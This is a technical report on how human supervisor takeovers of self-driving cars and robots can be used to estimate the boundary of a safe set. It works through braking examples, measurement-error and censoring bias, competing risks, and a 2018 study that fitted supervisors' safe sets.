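# What human takeovers reveal about the boundary of a safe set

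## Safe sets, takeovers and the several boundaries between them

Many automated systems run while a person watches, ready to step in. Test cars carry safety drivers, and a robot arm that is learning a task often has an engineer beside it with a hand near the stop button. This person is the *supervisor*, and a *takeover* is when the supervisor takes control of the system or stops it. Many papers call this an intervention. Developers log takeovers, and some researchers use the logs to estimate where safe operation ends. They assume that when a supervisor takes over, the system has just reached the limit of safety.

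A simple case shows why the assumption needs care. A car drives itself at constant speed along a straight road toward a stalled truck, with a supervisor at the wheel. At some point the supervisor is no longer content to wait, and about a second later brakes. The log records a takeover, with the car's distance from the truck and its speed at that instant. Had nobody braked, the car would have reached a point from which even the hardest braking could not stop it short of the truck. An engineer who wants to locate that point has only the log, which records the earlier point where the supervisor braked.

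### The safe set and its edge

Control engineers describe a system by its *state*, the numbers that, together with the commands, determine its future motion. Distance and speed are enough for the car and the truck. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of safe control, uses the example of a small vehicle driving around a race track, whose state has five numbers: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn.

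The *keep-out set* is the set of states that count as failure. These are usually collisions, but a designer may add others. For example, the vehicle on the race track also fails if it exceeds 1.5 metres per second.

The *safe set* is the set of states from which some available control keeps the system out of the keep-out set for all future time. Mathematicians call such states viable. The safe set depends on the strength of the brakes and the grip of the tyres, so each combination of machine and surface has its own. A state is safe if such a control exists, even if the automation would not choose it. The boundary of the safe set, under the system's real dynamics and control limits, is the *true edge*.

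A car can therefore be certain to crash before it touches anything. *Inevitable collision states* defines such a state for robots in general as one from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the robot follows. The cause is momentum. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on motion planning, points out that a robot that stopped the instant its controls went to zero would have no such states outside the obstacle itself. For a robot with momentum, the region of these states grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does. On the race track, Wang and colleagues computed the largest safe set at several speeds and found that it shrinks away from the track boundary as the vehicle goes faster.

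Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, measured how many states are lost in this way. They sampled 12,000 states of a simulated model race car around an obstacle and tried 22 emergency manoeuvres from each. For 2.60% of the states clear of the obstacle, none of the manoeuvres provided an escape. The share was 0.34% at speeds below 1 metre per second and 4.37% at speeds above 4. When the researchers allowed only one manoeuvre, 6.53% of the clear states looked lost, and the figure settled only at around eighteen manoeuvres. A driver who considers only braking therefore has a smaller safe set than the car does.

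### Functions that mark the edge, and filters that use them

To compute with these sets, engineers replace them with functions of the state. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the keep-out set, counted as negative inside it. The *safety value function* is

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controls}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; l(x(t)),$$

the closest the system ever comes to failure when the best possible controls steer it from $x$ onward. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the true edge and negative outside. Because the present moment is one of the moments in the minimum, $V$ can never exceed $l$. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses this to write $V$ as the plain distance minus a correction for the robot's dynamics. The correction is the amount by which distance alone overstates safety. It is expensive to compute: the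 standard solver works on a grid over all the state variables, which confines it to robots with few of them.

A *control barrier function* $h$ asks for less. Its zero level marks a safe boundary, which may lie well inside the true edge, and at every state within that boundary some available control must satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly. As the system comes closer the permitted rate shrinks, and on the boundary $h$ may not fall at all. Building a controller from such a function is fairly easy, Wang and colleagues note, while finding the function in the first place is hard, and no universal recipe exists.

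In practice, either function is used in a *safety filter*, which changes a controller's action only when that action would take the system out of the estimated safe set. Some filters wait until the system reaches the estimated edge and then switch to a fallback controller. Others solve a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed.

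A filter with its boundary in the wrong place can be worse than no filter. Vamsi and colleagues ran a simulated race car on 200 track layouts at 4 metres per second. With the planner alone, the car hit something or left the track on 12 of them. When they added a filter whose barrier was designed for a simpler vehicle, without sliding tyres or motor lag, the count rose to 70. With a barrier trained on the outcomes of emergency manoeuvres, it fell to zero.

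### Four boundaries on the road to the truck

An engineer could in principle use the log entry from the opening scene to learn about any of four boundaries, which lie at different distances from the truck.

Nearest is the *collision edge*, the boundary of the keep-out set, where bumper meets tailgate. Only the shapes of things matter to it.

The true boundary of the safe set lies farther back, at the last state from which an ideal controller could still prevent a crash by acting at once. Drivers know it as the point of no return. *Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries* (Bärgman, Smith and Werneke, 2015) calls it the safety-zone boundary and describes it as the point at which nothing the driver can do will avoid a crash.

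A real driver does not act at once, and so reaches a limit sooner, the *human edge*. UN Regulation 157, which sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping, contains a model of a "competent and careful" driver that gives an idea of how much sooner. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) gives the model's numbers for another car cutting in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 before the brakes can come on, and the deceleration then takes 0.6 seconds to build to 7.6 metres per second squared. At motorway speed the car covers more than thirty metres before braking starts. Steering is also delayed. The driver model in *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) includes a cognitive delay and then a neuromuscular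 response between what the driver sees and what the front wheels do.

The order of these three edges follows from their definitions. If a particular person's late and clumsy response keeps the car from hitting the truck, then some control can prevent the collision, so the state belongs to the safe set. The human edge therefore can't lie beyond the true edge, and the true edge can't lie beyond the collision edge.

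The *comfort edge* is where the supervisor is no longer content to leave the system alone. It bounds what *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) treats as the supervisor's own safe set, which depends on that person's mental picture of how the robot moves. The distance or time between the comfort edge and the true edge is the *comfort margin*. For plain braking, this margin corresponds to the discomfort zone in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021), which divides the space ahead of the car into three zones. The danger zone extends as far as the car travels in its hardest possible stop, the discomfort zone runs from there to the end of a comfortable stop, and everything beyond is safe. The discomfort zone can be long, because even aggressive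 human drivers keep their accelerations well within a car's physical limits (*Comfort by Construction*, 2026).

Drivers' comfort also changes with mood and motive, even when the physics is the same. On a test track, Bärgman and colleagues had drivers turn left across the path of an oncoming balloon car and narrowed the gap until each driver refused to go first. They measured the gap as the time between one car leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it. For the 20 drivers with usable data, the median of the smallest accepted gap was 2.26 seconds in everyday driving and 1.50 seconds when they drove as if late for a job interview.

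The comfort edge has no logically fixed position relative to the other three. A cautious supervisor grows uneasy long before the robot reaches the human edge, while an inattentive or overconfident one may still be comfortable beyond it. McPherson and colleagues assume in their model that supervisors always act while the robot is still inside the true safe set. This is a reasonable starting point for alert people watching slow robots, but much of what we can prove from a takeover depends on it.

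The edge a safety filter needs depends on what happens after it triggers. A filter that brakes or steers by itself needs the true edge, with an allowance for its own delays and for an imperfect fallback controller. A system that responds to danger by calling on the person needs the human edge, because the person will have to avert the danger. The comfort edge doesn't exactly suit either purpose. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues, 2023) discusses the choice for automatic emergency braking and steering. Some designs trigger just before a crash becomes unavoidable, and others trigger as soon as the driver has missed the last chance to avoid it comfortably. Drivers find a system that acts even earlier a nuisance.

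A takeover, by contrast, lies closest to the comfort edge, partly by design. The supervision scheme in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) has the human take control while there is still time to avoid the crash comfortably, a rule most safety drivers would recognise. In the laboratory study by McPherson and colleagues, about nine in ten takeovers came while the robot was still inside its true safe set. The recorded point is not exactly on the comfort edge, because the car keeps moving toward the truck during the *reaction latency*, the time between the state that prompts a takeover and the recorded takeover.

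### Kinds of takeover

Some takeovers are handovers, in which the person takes control and drives. Others are emergency stops, in which the person only presses a button and the machine stops itself. A handover leaves a record of how the person got out of trouble, and the relevant boundary depends on that person's skill as well as their reaction time. With an emergency stop, the boundary depends only on when the person presses the button and how the machine stops. Whether stopping is safe also depends on the machine, since a car at rest is usually safe but a drone with its motors off falls.

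In either case, if the car missed the truck and nobody moved the truck, then an escape existed and the state at the takeover was inside the safe set. A successful takeover can therefore show that the true edge lies beyond that state, but not how far beyond.

Supervisors take over for safety, but also because they dislike what the system is doing or because it is doing nothing. With the learned filter in place, the race car of Vamsi and colleagues had no unsafe runs at 4 metres per second, but it stalled in 31 of 200. A supervisor would have had to step in to get it moving again, and anyone reading a log that didn't record reasons would have counted those 31 stalls as examples of danger. Preference is harder to separate from safety, since a driver who takes over because the car seems too close to a cyclist may be acting on taste, fear or both.

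A person may take over for safety before the state is dangerous, because of what they expect the system to do. This is an *anticipatory takeover*. For example, the supervisor behind the stalled truck may brake early because the same car failed to respond to a parked van the day before.

An *unneeded takeover*, which some papers call a false positive, is one in a case that the system would have handled safely alone. A takeover inside the safe set can still be necessary, because the need depends on what the automation was about to do, and the safe set only describes what the machine could do. Suppose the car's sensors have missed the truck. The car may still have ample room to stop, so its state is safe by definition, but the automation will not use that room and the driver has to take over.

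### Why engineers use takeovers as labels

One reason to learn a safety boundary from takeovers, despite these complications, is that failures are scarce and expensive. The near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied came from a project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteer drivers in the United States over two years. A search of its database for dangerous cut-ins returned 685 events, of which three were crashes. After the researchers excluded cases with poor video, distracted drivers or the wrong kind of manoeuvre, 38 near-crashes remained. A robotics laboratory can cause failures deliberately, but each one may destroy a robot, and nobody would try it with people nearby.

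The other reason is that safety is hard to specify by hand. The methods above assume that someone has written down the keep-out set and, for most of them, the dynamics too. That is feasible for a truck on a road but much harder for a robot that must not alarm a patient or crush a ripe tomato. Rules for human-like caution go wrong even in well-studied traffic. Regulation 157 contains a second driver model, which brakes in proportion to the threat. Olleja and colleagues replayed their 38 near-crashes with each model in place of the real driver. The competent and careful driver model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. The second model generally braked substantially earlier than the humans, and the researchers thought it might be oversensitive to sideways movements of the other car.

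Takeovers avoid both difficulties. Supervision that has to happen anyway produces them, and many happen close to a failure without ending in one. The supervisor also considers things that no one has managed to write as a formula. To infer a boundary from the log, however, an engineer needs a *takeover model*, a rule for when a supervisor takes over, or the probability of a takeover, given the states and actions so far. The crudest model treats every takeover as a point on the true boundary.

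## A measurement model of where takeovers fall

The simplest takeover model assumes that supervisors take over exactly at the edge of the safe set, without delay. A better model gives the distance between the edge and the recorded takeover, which we can calculate by hand for the car approaching the stalled truck. The example and its derivations are original to this report, but the statistical results they rely on come from the cited works.

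### One supervisor at three speeds

Suppose the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, so its true edge lies $v^2/16$ metres from the truck. The supervisor knows where this edge is, wants 20 metres in hand, and decides to brake when the car reaches that point. The takeover follows 0.8 seconds later, after another $0.8v$ metres of travel. The log therefore shows a takeover at distance

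$$D = \frac{v^2}{16} + 20 - 0.8v$$

from the truck, which is $20 - 0.8v$ metres before the edge. This last quantity is the *offset* of the takeover. It is positive inside the safe set and negative outside. While the car can still stop, the offset equals the safety value function, because a car at distance $d$ that brakes as hard as it can comes to rest $d - v^2/16$ metres short of the truck.

| Speed (m/s) | True edge (m from truck) | Decision (m from truck) | Recorded takeover (m from truck) | Offset (m) | Takeover distance minus 4 m |
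|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 26.25 | 18.25 | +12 | 14.25 |
| 20 | 25 | 45 | 29 | +4 | 25 |
| 30 | 56.25 | 76.25 | 52.25 | −4 | 48.25 |

At 30 metres per second, the car covers 24 metres between the supervisor's decision and the brakes coming on. If the supervisor decides 20 metres before the point of no return, the car still hits the truck at 8 metres per second.

An engineer might average the three offsets, get 4 metres, and estimate the edge by moving every recorded takeover 4 metres closer to the truck. The last column of the table shows the result. At 10 metres per second the estimate is 8 metres too cautious. At 30 it is 8 metres too close, and a safety filter that waited until that point to brake would hit the truck at about 11 metres per second. Without any correction, the boundary is still too cautious at low speed and becomes unsafe above 25 metres per second, where the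 offset changes sign. Any fixed correction toward the truck lowers the speed at which the boundary becomes unsafe. To be safe at 30, the engineer would have to move the boundary 4 metres away from the truck, which would leave it 16 metres too cautious at 10.

A single correction in seconds does not fit either. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, describes time-to-brake, the time left in which braking can still avoid a critical situation. Some systems start emergency braking when it reaches zero. In the example, the time-to-brake at the takeover is 1.2 seconds at the lowest speed, 0.2 at the middle one and −0.13 at the highest.

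### The parts of an offset

Real supervisors also differ from one another, look ahead and make errors. For takeover $j$ by supervisor $i$, at speed $v_{ij}$, we can write the offset as

$$o_{ij} = m + s_i + A_{ij} - \tau v_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the average comfort margin, $s_i$ is the difference between supervisor $i$'s margin and that average, and $\tau$ is the reaction latency. The noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers whatever makes the same supervisor take over at different points in identical approaches.

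The remaining term, $A_{ij}$, is anticipation. It is positive when the supervisor expects the car to do something wrong and acts early, and negative when the supervisor expects the car to correct itself and waits. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes some experts who failed to react in time while supervising simulated agents, and others who could see the agent slowly going wrong but may have waited to see whether it would recover.

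Anticipation is hard to distinguish from the other terms. A supervisor who expects trouble may decide earlier, or may keep a foot over the brake and respond faster. At 20 metres per second, cutting the latency from 0.8 to 0.5 seconds moves the takeover 6 metres farther from the truck, as would deciding 6 metres earlier. An experimenter has to hold speed and distance fixed and vary what the supervisor has seen the system do before to isolate anticipation.

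### What a range of speeds can separate

If the margin is a fixed number of metres, offsets at two speeds are enough to separate it from the latency. The offsets in the table give $m - 10\tau = 12$ and $m - 30\tau = -4$, so $\tau$ is 0.8 seconds and $m$ is 20 metres. One speed is not enough, because an offset of 4 metres at 20 metres per second fits a margin of 20 metres with a latency of 0.8 seconds, a margin of 34 metres with a latency of 1.5 seconds, or a margin of 4 metres with no latency.

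Variation in speed also helps distinguish two sources of noise. Uncertainty about where to act scatters the takeovers by the same distance at every speed, whereas a latency that varies by 0.2 seconds scatters them by 2 metres at 10 metres per second and by 6 metres at 30 metres per second.

Many drivers, though, think of a safe gap as a time. If the supervisor decides $h$ seconds before the edge, the margin is $hv$ metres and the offset becomes

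$$o = hv - \tau v = (h - \tau)v.$$

Takeover positions depend only on the difference $h - \tau$, so testing at more speeds cannot separate the margin $h$ from the latency $\tau$. A margin of 1.8 seconds with a latency of 0.8 produces the same takeovers as a margin of 1.5 with a latency of 0.5. The true edge lies $(h - \tau)v$ metres beyond the takeover in both cases, so locating it does not require separate values. But a designer who wants the robot to stay where people are content does need them, because the comfort edge lies $\tau v$ metres before the takeover and $\tau$ is unknown.

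A margin may also combine a fixed distance with a fixed time. The offsets in the table fit a supervisor with a latency of 1.3 seconds who wants a margin of 20 metres plus the distance travelled in half a second. Estimating latency from the slope of such data therefore requires an assumption about how the margin grows with speed.

So far the engineer has known the true edge and could compute the offsets from it. Suppose instead that the braking strength is unknown and the log contains only the distances $D$. The engineer can fit a curve to them with a constant, a term in $v$ and a term in $v^2$, but the last term gives the braking strength the supervisor believes the car has. The supervisor in the example knows the real figure, so the fit to the distances in the table returns exactly 8 metres per second squared. If the supervisor believed the figure was 10, the takeovers would come 17, 24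 and 41 metres from the truck at the three speeds, and the same fit would return 10. It would have no residual error, so the engineer couldn't detect the mistake from the fit. At 30 metres per second it would place the edge 45 metres from the truck, which is 11 metres too close. The engineer therefore has to learn the real braking strength some other way.

Errors in the recorded speed also bias the fit. In classical error, the instrument reads the true value plus independent noise. *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, a simulation study from epidemiology, restates the textbook result that this error multiplies the fitted slope by the reliability ratio, which is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the readings. Suppose the true speeds in a log centre on 20 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, and the speedometer error has a standard deviation of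 1. The ratio is then 4/(4 + 1), or 4/5. If the engineer knew the offsets from some independent source, the fitted latency would shrink from 0.8 to 0.64 seconds.

In practice the engineer usually computes the edge from the same speed reading, which reverses the bias. A reading that is 1 metre per second too high puts the computed edge about 2.5 metres too far from the truck and makes the offset look smaller by the same amount. High readings therefore tend to occur with small offsets, as they would if the latency were long. With the same numbers, the fitted latency is 1.14 seconds and the margin is about 27 metres. A wider range of speeds removes most of this bias. With equal numbers of takeovers at 10, 20 and 30 metres per second, the fitted latency is 0.83 seconds.

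Classical error also makes a quadratic relation look more linear, as *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes. A flatter curve implies better brakes, so an engineer who estimates braking strength from the $v^2$ term would overestimate it, which is dangerous. In the narrow range of speeds above, with normally distributed speeds and errors, a true deceleration of 8 metres per second squared would look like 12.5.

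An experimenter can avoid most of this by assigning the speeds. If the cruise control is set to 20 and the true speed varies around that value, the result is Berkson error, which does not bias a simple linear slope. The analysis should then use the assigned speed rather than the speedometer reading.

### Repeated judgement

The noise term also rests on an unstated assumption that the supervisor judges each approach only once. A supervisor who watches a car for several seconds judges it many times, and will take over if it seems unsafe even once.

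Suppose each judgement has its own normally distributed error, and the car is one standard deviation short of the threshold at which the supervisor means to act. The chance that any one judgement triggers a takeover is about 16%. If the car stays there for ten independent judgements, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.841^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

So the supervisor takes over before the threshold about 82% of the time. If the car passes through the same stretch five times as fast, the supervisor has time for only two judgements, and the chance drops to 29%. Slower approaches therefore produce earlier takeovers, even when the supervisor's threshold stays the same.

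This looks like latency in the data. In the braking example, if the supervisor judges five times a second with an error of 5 metres, the decision comes on average about 2 metres before the intended point at 10 metres per second and about 2 metres after it at 30. Fitting a straight line to the offsets gives a latency of 1.0 seconds and a margin of 24 metres, but the true values are 0.8 seconds and 20 metres. Half of the extra 0.2 seconds comes from waiting for the next judgement, and the rest comes from the repeated chances to act early.

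The size of the bias depends on how independent the judgements are. If a person misjudges the gap in the same way throughout an approach, the chance after ten looks is still 16%. Real supervisors presumably fall between this case and full independence. The supervisor model of McPherson and colleagues draws a new Gaussian error at every safety judgement, but their fitting procedure treats each takeover as a single draw around the margin, so it doesn't account for the repeated chances.

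Statisticians have a general theory for events of this kind. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews models in which an event happens when a random process, such as a patient's declining health or the wear on a machine, first reaches a boundary. One of the simplest examples it gives is the number of rocket launches needed to put a given number of satellites into orbit. If only one satellite is needed, each launch corresponds to a judgement by the supervisor, and the first success corresponds to the takeover. The analogy is imperfect because a supervisor's chance of acting rises as the car gets closer.

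Lee and Whitmore note that in most applications of this theory, nobody can observe the process itself. Takeover data are more complete because the log records the car's distance and speed throughout the approach, but the supervisor's growing alarm remains hidden. When investigators see only event times, their estimates of where the process started and how fast it moved tend to be hard to separate, because the average time depends on the ratio of the two.

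People may also build up evidence over time instead of making separate judgements. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that model traffic decisions this way, with noisy evidence accumulating until it reaches a boundary. Seven of them compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold, and five of those seven found results more consistent with accumulation. The support is narrower than that count suggests, because two of the five analysed the same data and the other three share an author, who also co-wrote the review. The review left out takeovers from automation, so its evidence comes from people who were driving manually or walking.

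If the accumulation account is right, latency is not constant. Suppose evidence builds in proportion to speed. Accumulation then takes half as long at twice the speed, so the car covers the same distance during it, say 8 metres. If a supervisor starts accumulating evidence 20 metres before the edge and needs another 0.4 seconds to move the foot, the takeover happens at an offset of $12 - 0.4v$. The engineer's line fits perfectly and gives a margin of 12 metres and a latency of 0.4 seconds, although the whole response at 20 metres per second took 0.8 seconds.

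Accumulation models don't help isolate anticipation either. A person who expects trouble might start with some evidence already accumulated. Bontje and colleagues explain that this head start is indistinguishable from a lower boundary when a model has only one boundary and predicts only the timing of an action. We therefore can't tell a suspicious supervisor from a cautious one by the timing of takeovers alone. Likewise, when an accumulation model is fitted to response times without a wider model of perception and control, we can identify only the sum of the perceptual and motor delays.

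### Differences between supervisors

Suppose two people supervise the car at 20 metres per second. On average, one takes over 8 metres before the edge and the other takes over at the edge, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Their pooled takeovers have an average offset of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 4.5 metres. An engineer who treats the pooled data as coming from one person would overestimate how much each person varies and misjudge where each usually takes over. The engineer would also miss that the second person takes over too late in about half of their approaches.

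Pooling is common in research on human timing. In the review by Bontje and colleagues, fourteen publications fitted one set of parameters to everyone's data together, and only one added an analysis that estimated individuals as members of a group. Bontje and colleagues warn that a pooled distribution need not have the same form as any individual's.

The problem is worse when different people supervise at different speeds. For example, suppose a cautious supervisor, who leaves 4 metres more margin than average, works in town at 10 metres per second, and a bolder one, who leaves 4 metres less, works on the motorway at 30. Their average offsets are 16 and −8 metres. The line through these two points gives a latency of 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8, because its slope includes the difference between the two people's margins. If each person supervised at both speeds, the engineer could estimate $s_i$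 separately and recover the right latency.

This requires several takeovers per person. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007), a review of how statisticians model machines that fail and return to service, likewise explains that investigators can estimate how machines differ in proneness to failure only if they observe several failures per machine or if several machines share the same proneness. Even then, a single machine's history does not distinguish a fragile machine from one that past failures have weakened. Similarly, a supervisor who takes over early all afternoon may be cautious by nature or may have been frightened by something that morning.

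Adding more supervisors does not reveal an error that all of them share. If every supervisor wants a margin 5 metres larger than the engineer assumes, and the true edge is 5 metres closer to the truck than assumed, takeovers happen at the same distances as they would if both assumptions were correct.

### Runs without a takeover

On most approaches the supervisor does nothing, because the car brakes by itself or turns away. These runs are still informative, because if the car came within 10 metres of the edge without a takeover, any takeover would have happened closer than that. Statisticians call this right-censoring, where the observer knows that an event had not happened by a certain time but not whether or when it would have happened later.

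If the engineer leaves such runs out, the supervisor looks more cautious than they are. Suppose that at 10 metres per second a supervisor takes over 8, 12 or 16 metres before the edge with equal probability, for an average of 12. If the car always brakes by itself 10 metres before the edge, the log contains only the takeovers at 12 and 16 metres, which average 14. In *Empirical Risk Minimization under Random Censorship*, Ausset and Clémençon (2019) describe the same error more generally, warning that learning methods that ignore censoring can severely underestimate the time until an event occurs.

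The standard remedy is a likelihood in which each run contributes the probability or density of what was observed. In the likelihood that Lee and Whitmore set out for medical data, a patient who died contributes the probability density at the time of death, and a survivor contributes the probability of living at least as long as they were observed. For supervision, a takeover contributes the density at its offset, and a run without a takeover that came within $c$ metres of the edge contributes the probability that the offset is smaller than $c$.

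That holds for a supervisor who is watching. If there is a chance $q$ that the person was not paying attention during the run, the silent run contributes

$$q + (1 - q)\,P(o < c).$$

The evidence from a silent run weakens quickly as $q$ grows. Suppose someone claims that this supervisor, when attentive, never lets the car come within 10 metres of the edge. With $q = 0$, one silent run past that point refutes the claim. With $q = 0.2$, the same run has a probability of 0.2 under the claim and 0.47 under the three-way spread above, so it favours the spread by only 2.3 to 1. Lee and Whitmore describe a comparable medical model, in which some subjects are not susceptible and never reach the endpoint.

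Methods that learn from takeovers often depend on supervisors rarely being inattentive. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a method for training driving agents under human supervision, assumes that at each step the expert has at most a small probability of failing to take over when the agent chooses an unsafe action. If lapses were independent with a probability of 0.1, a supervisor would miss three unsafe actions in a row one time in a thousand. But distraction lasts for seconds, so a supervisor who misses one step will probably miss the next. Many steps without a takeover in one run are therefore little better evidence of safety than one such step.

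The usual analysis also requires the censoring to be non-informative. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* explains that the time at which observation stopped must carry no further information about when the event would have come. Supervised driving tends to violate this condition, since the car brakes by itself in response to the same truck that worries the supervisor. Analysts can test how much the assumption matters. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* allows the failure rate to jump at the moment of censoring by an amount the analyst can vary. An engineer could likewise assume that supervisors would have been twice or half as likely to take over after the car braked, and see how far the estimated comfort edge moves.

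All of this concerns the comfort edge. The supervisor's attention is irrelevant to the true edge, because a run without a collision shows that an escape existed, just as a successful takeover does.

### The outcome that a takeover removes

Suppose the supervisor takes over at 10 metres per second, 12 metres before the edge. The car may have detected the truck and been about to brake 5 metres later, or it may not have detected the truck at all. The takeover looks the same in both cases and prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done, so the log doesn't show whether the takeover was needed.

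More data of the same kind would not solve this. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered animals exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a potential time of death, and an experiment reveals only the earliest. Tsiatis proved that some model with independent potential times reproduces any such data exactly. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence, and the assumption can be badly wrong. In a worked example with two dependent causes, the chance of living to age 4 if only the first cause existed is 67%, but the customary calculation, which assumes independence, gives 30%.

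For a supervised car, the two potential times are the time of the collision, if nobody acts, and the time of the takeover. They are surely dependent, because the approaching collision prompts the takeover. Reliability engineers face the same difficulty when a crew services a machine before it breaks. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* calls independence unreasonable in this case, since the crew is likely to know something about the machine's condition. It describes an alternative assumption that does identify the distribution of failure times, which is that whether the crew acts before the failure does not depend on when the failure would have come. The failures that the crew does not prevent are then typical of all failures. This assumption is implausible for supervisors too, because a supervisor with a latency of 0.8 seconds can never prevent a collision that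 comes half a second after a fault, but usually prevents one that would result from a slow drift out of the lane.

Variation in circumstances can help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions, for two standard families of models, under which the negative result no longer holds if additional variables are measured. Varying the speed in the braking example plays a similar role, and in both cases the answer depends on the assumed form of the model.

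An engineer can still bound the collision rate without a supervisor when such assumptions are missing. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, attribute the sharp bounds for two competing causes to Peterson. If 1,000 runs include one collision and 40 takeovers, the car alone would have crashed in 1 to 41 of them, a rate between 0.1% and 4.1%. The takeovers themselves do not narrow that range.

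A related mistake is to train a risk model on collisions alone, because states from which supervisors always rescue the car would then look safe. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, describe the same problem in hospitals. If doctors always treat a certain group of high-risk patients in time, those patients never suffer the adverse event, and a learning algorithm scores their symptoms as low risk. A hospital that relied on these scores might then leave such patients untreated.

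Dyagilev and Saria instead asked which of two states is more severe. Clinicians find this comparison easier than assigning a number, and it depends less on who received treatment. Supervisors could compare pairs of driving situations in the same way. That would rank the situations by danger, but would not show where in the ranking the true boundary of the safe set lies.

### Fixing the edge from outside

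Takeovers alone don't determine where the edge is, so the estimate needs other information, most directly knowledge of the dynamics. A braking test on an empty track measures the car's deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which gives the true edge at every speed. The result holds only for the surface tested. On a wet road where the car manages 5 metres per second squared, the edge at 20 metres per second moves from 25 to 40 metres, so a takeover at 29 metres is 11 metres beyond the edge instead of 4 metres inside it.

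The braking after a takeover can show how far from the edge the supervisor took over. If the supervisor brakes as hard as possible and the car stops 12 metres short of the truck, the offset was 12 metres. If the car hits the truck at 8 metres per second under full braking, it had passed the edge $8^2/16 = 4$ metres before the takeover. Most people brake more gently, in which case the remaining gap is only a lower bound on the offset. For example, a driver travelling at 10 metres per second who takes over 18.25 metres from the truck and brakes at half strength stops 5.75 metres short, although the true offset is 12 metres.

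Recorded failures can also help locate the boundary, particularly when an experimenter can return to the moments before them. *FailPoint-X* (2026) does this with robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. For each failure, an annotator marked an interval of frames from the earliest point at which it might have begun to a point by which it had certainly happened. The operator then took over from ten restored states within the interval. Across 242 failures, the operator's success rate was 88.8%. Most of these states were therefore recoverable, even though the failure might already have begun, so the onset of a failure is a poor estimate of the point of no return. The unsuccessful attempts are harder to interpret, since a more skilled operator might have succeeded. One person did all the annotation and all the takeovers, so differences between operators were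 not measured.

An engineer can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, starting from the state at that moment. Letting the car's own software drive in the simulation shows whether the takeover was needed, while searching over all possible controls shows whether the state was in the safe set. Running the car's software requires the same version that was driving and an accurate copy of the data from its sensors. In traffic, both methods also require a model of how other drivers would have responded.

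Even with an anchor for the edge, the latency can't be separated from a margin in seconds unless there is more information. An experimenter can separate them by controlling when the evidence first appears. Bontje and colleagues describe one study in which the oncoming car appeared at the instant the driver stopped at the line, and another that blocked the view of the intersection until the decision could begin. Outside the laboratory, engineers can ask people about their takeovers. Zhu and colleagues had their human experts state, after each takeover, how much accumulated error they had been tolerating. In their model a distracted expert has a higher tolerance, so one number covers both lateness and leniency. They assume that people know in hindsight roughly how late they were, but concede that people are often inaccurate when they give a figure.

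## A laboratory study that fitted supervisors' safe sets

The idea of treating takeovers as noisy samples from the boundary of a safe set comes from the 2018 study by McPherson, Scobee and colleagues. They wanted to reduce unneeded takeovers, which use up the limited attention of a person supervising a whole team of robots. These takeovers happen easily. A robot may have detected an obstacle and be about to turn at the last safe moment, but the supervisor doesn't know that, gets nervous first and takes over. They proposed using each supervisor's earlier takeovers to learn where that person gets nervous, and then making the robots turn there. They were therefore estimating the comfort edge. They already knew the true edge, because they had programmed the robots.

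### A supervisor with a mental picture of the robot

In their model, the supervisor works like a safety filter that relies on a possibly wrong mental picture of how the robot moves. This picture gives each state $x$ a safety value $V_S(x)$. The supervisor wants a margin $\mu$ and takes over when

$$V_S(x) = \mu + w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The model borrows from cognitive science, where some researchers propose that people predict how objects move by running a noisy simulation in their heads. McPherson and colleagues did not test whether supervisors think this way.

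Their simulated robots drove at a constant 3 units of distance per second (taking the simulation's time unit as a second) and could turn at up to 1 radian per second, so the tightest circle they could drive had a radius of 3 units. For a robot heading straight for the centre of a round obstacle, the safety value works out as

$$V = \sqrt{d^2 + R^2} - R - r,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the centre, $R$ the turning radius and $r$ the radius of the obstacle. If the obstacle has a radius of 1 unit, the true edge lies 2.65 units from its centre. A supervisor who believes the robot can turn at only 0.75 radians per second pictures a turning radius of 4 and puts the edge at 3 units. Another supervisor, who knows the true turning rate but wants a margin of 0.24, takes over at the same point.

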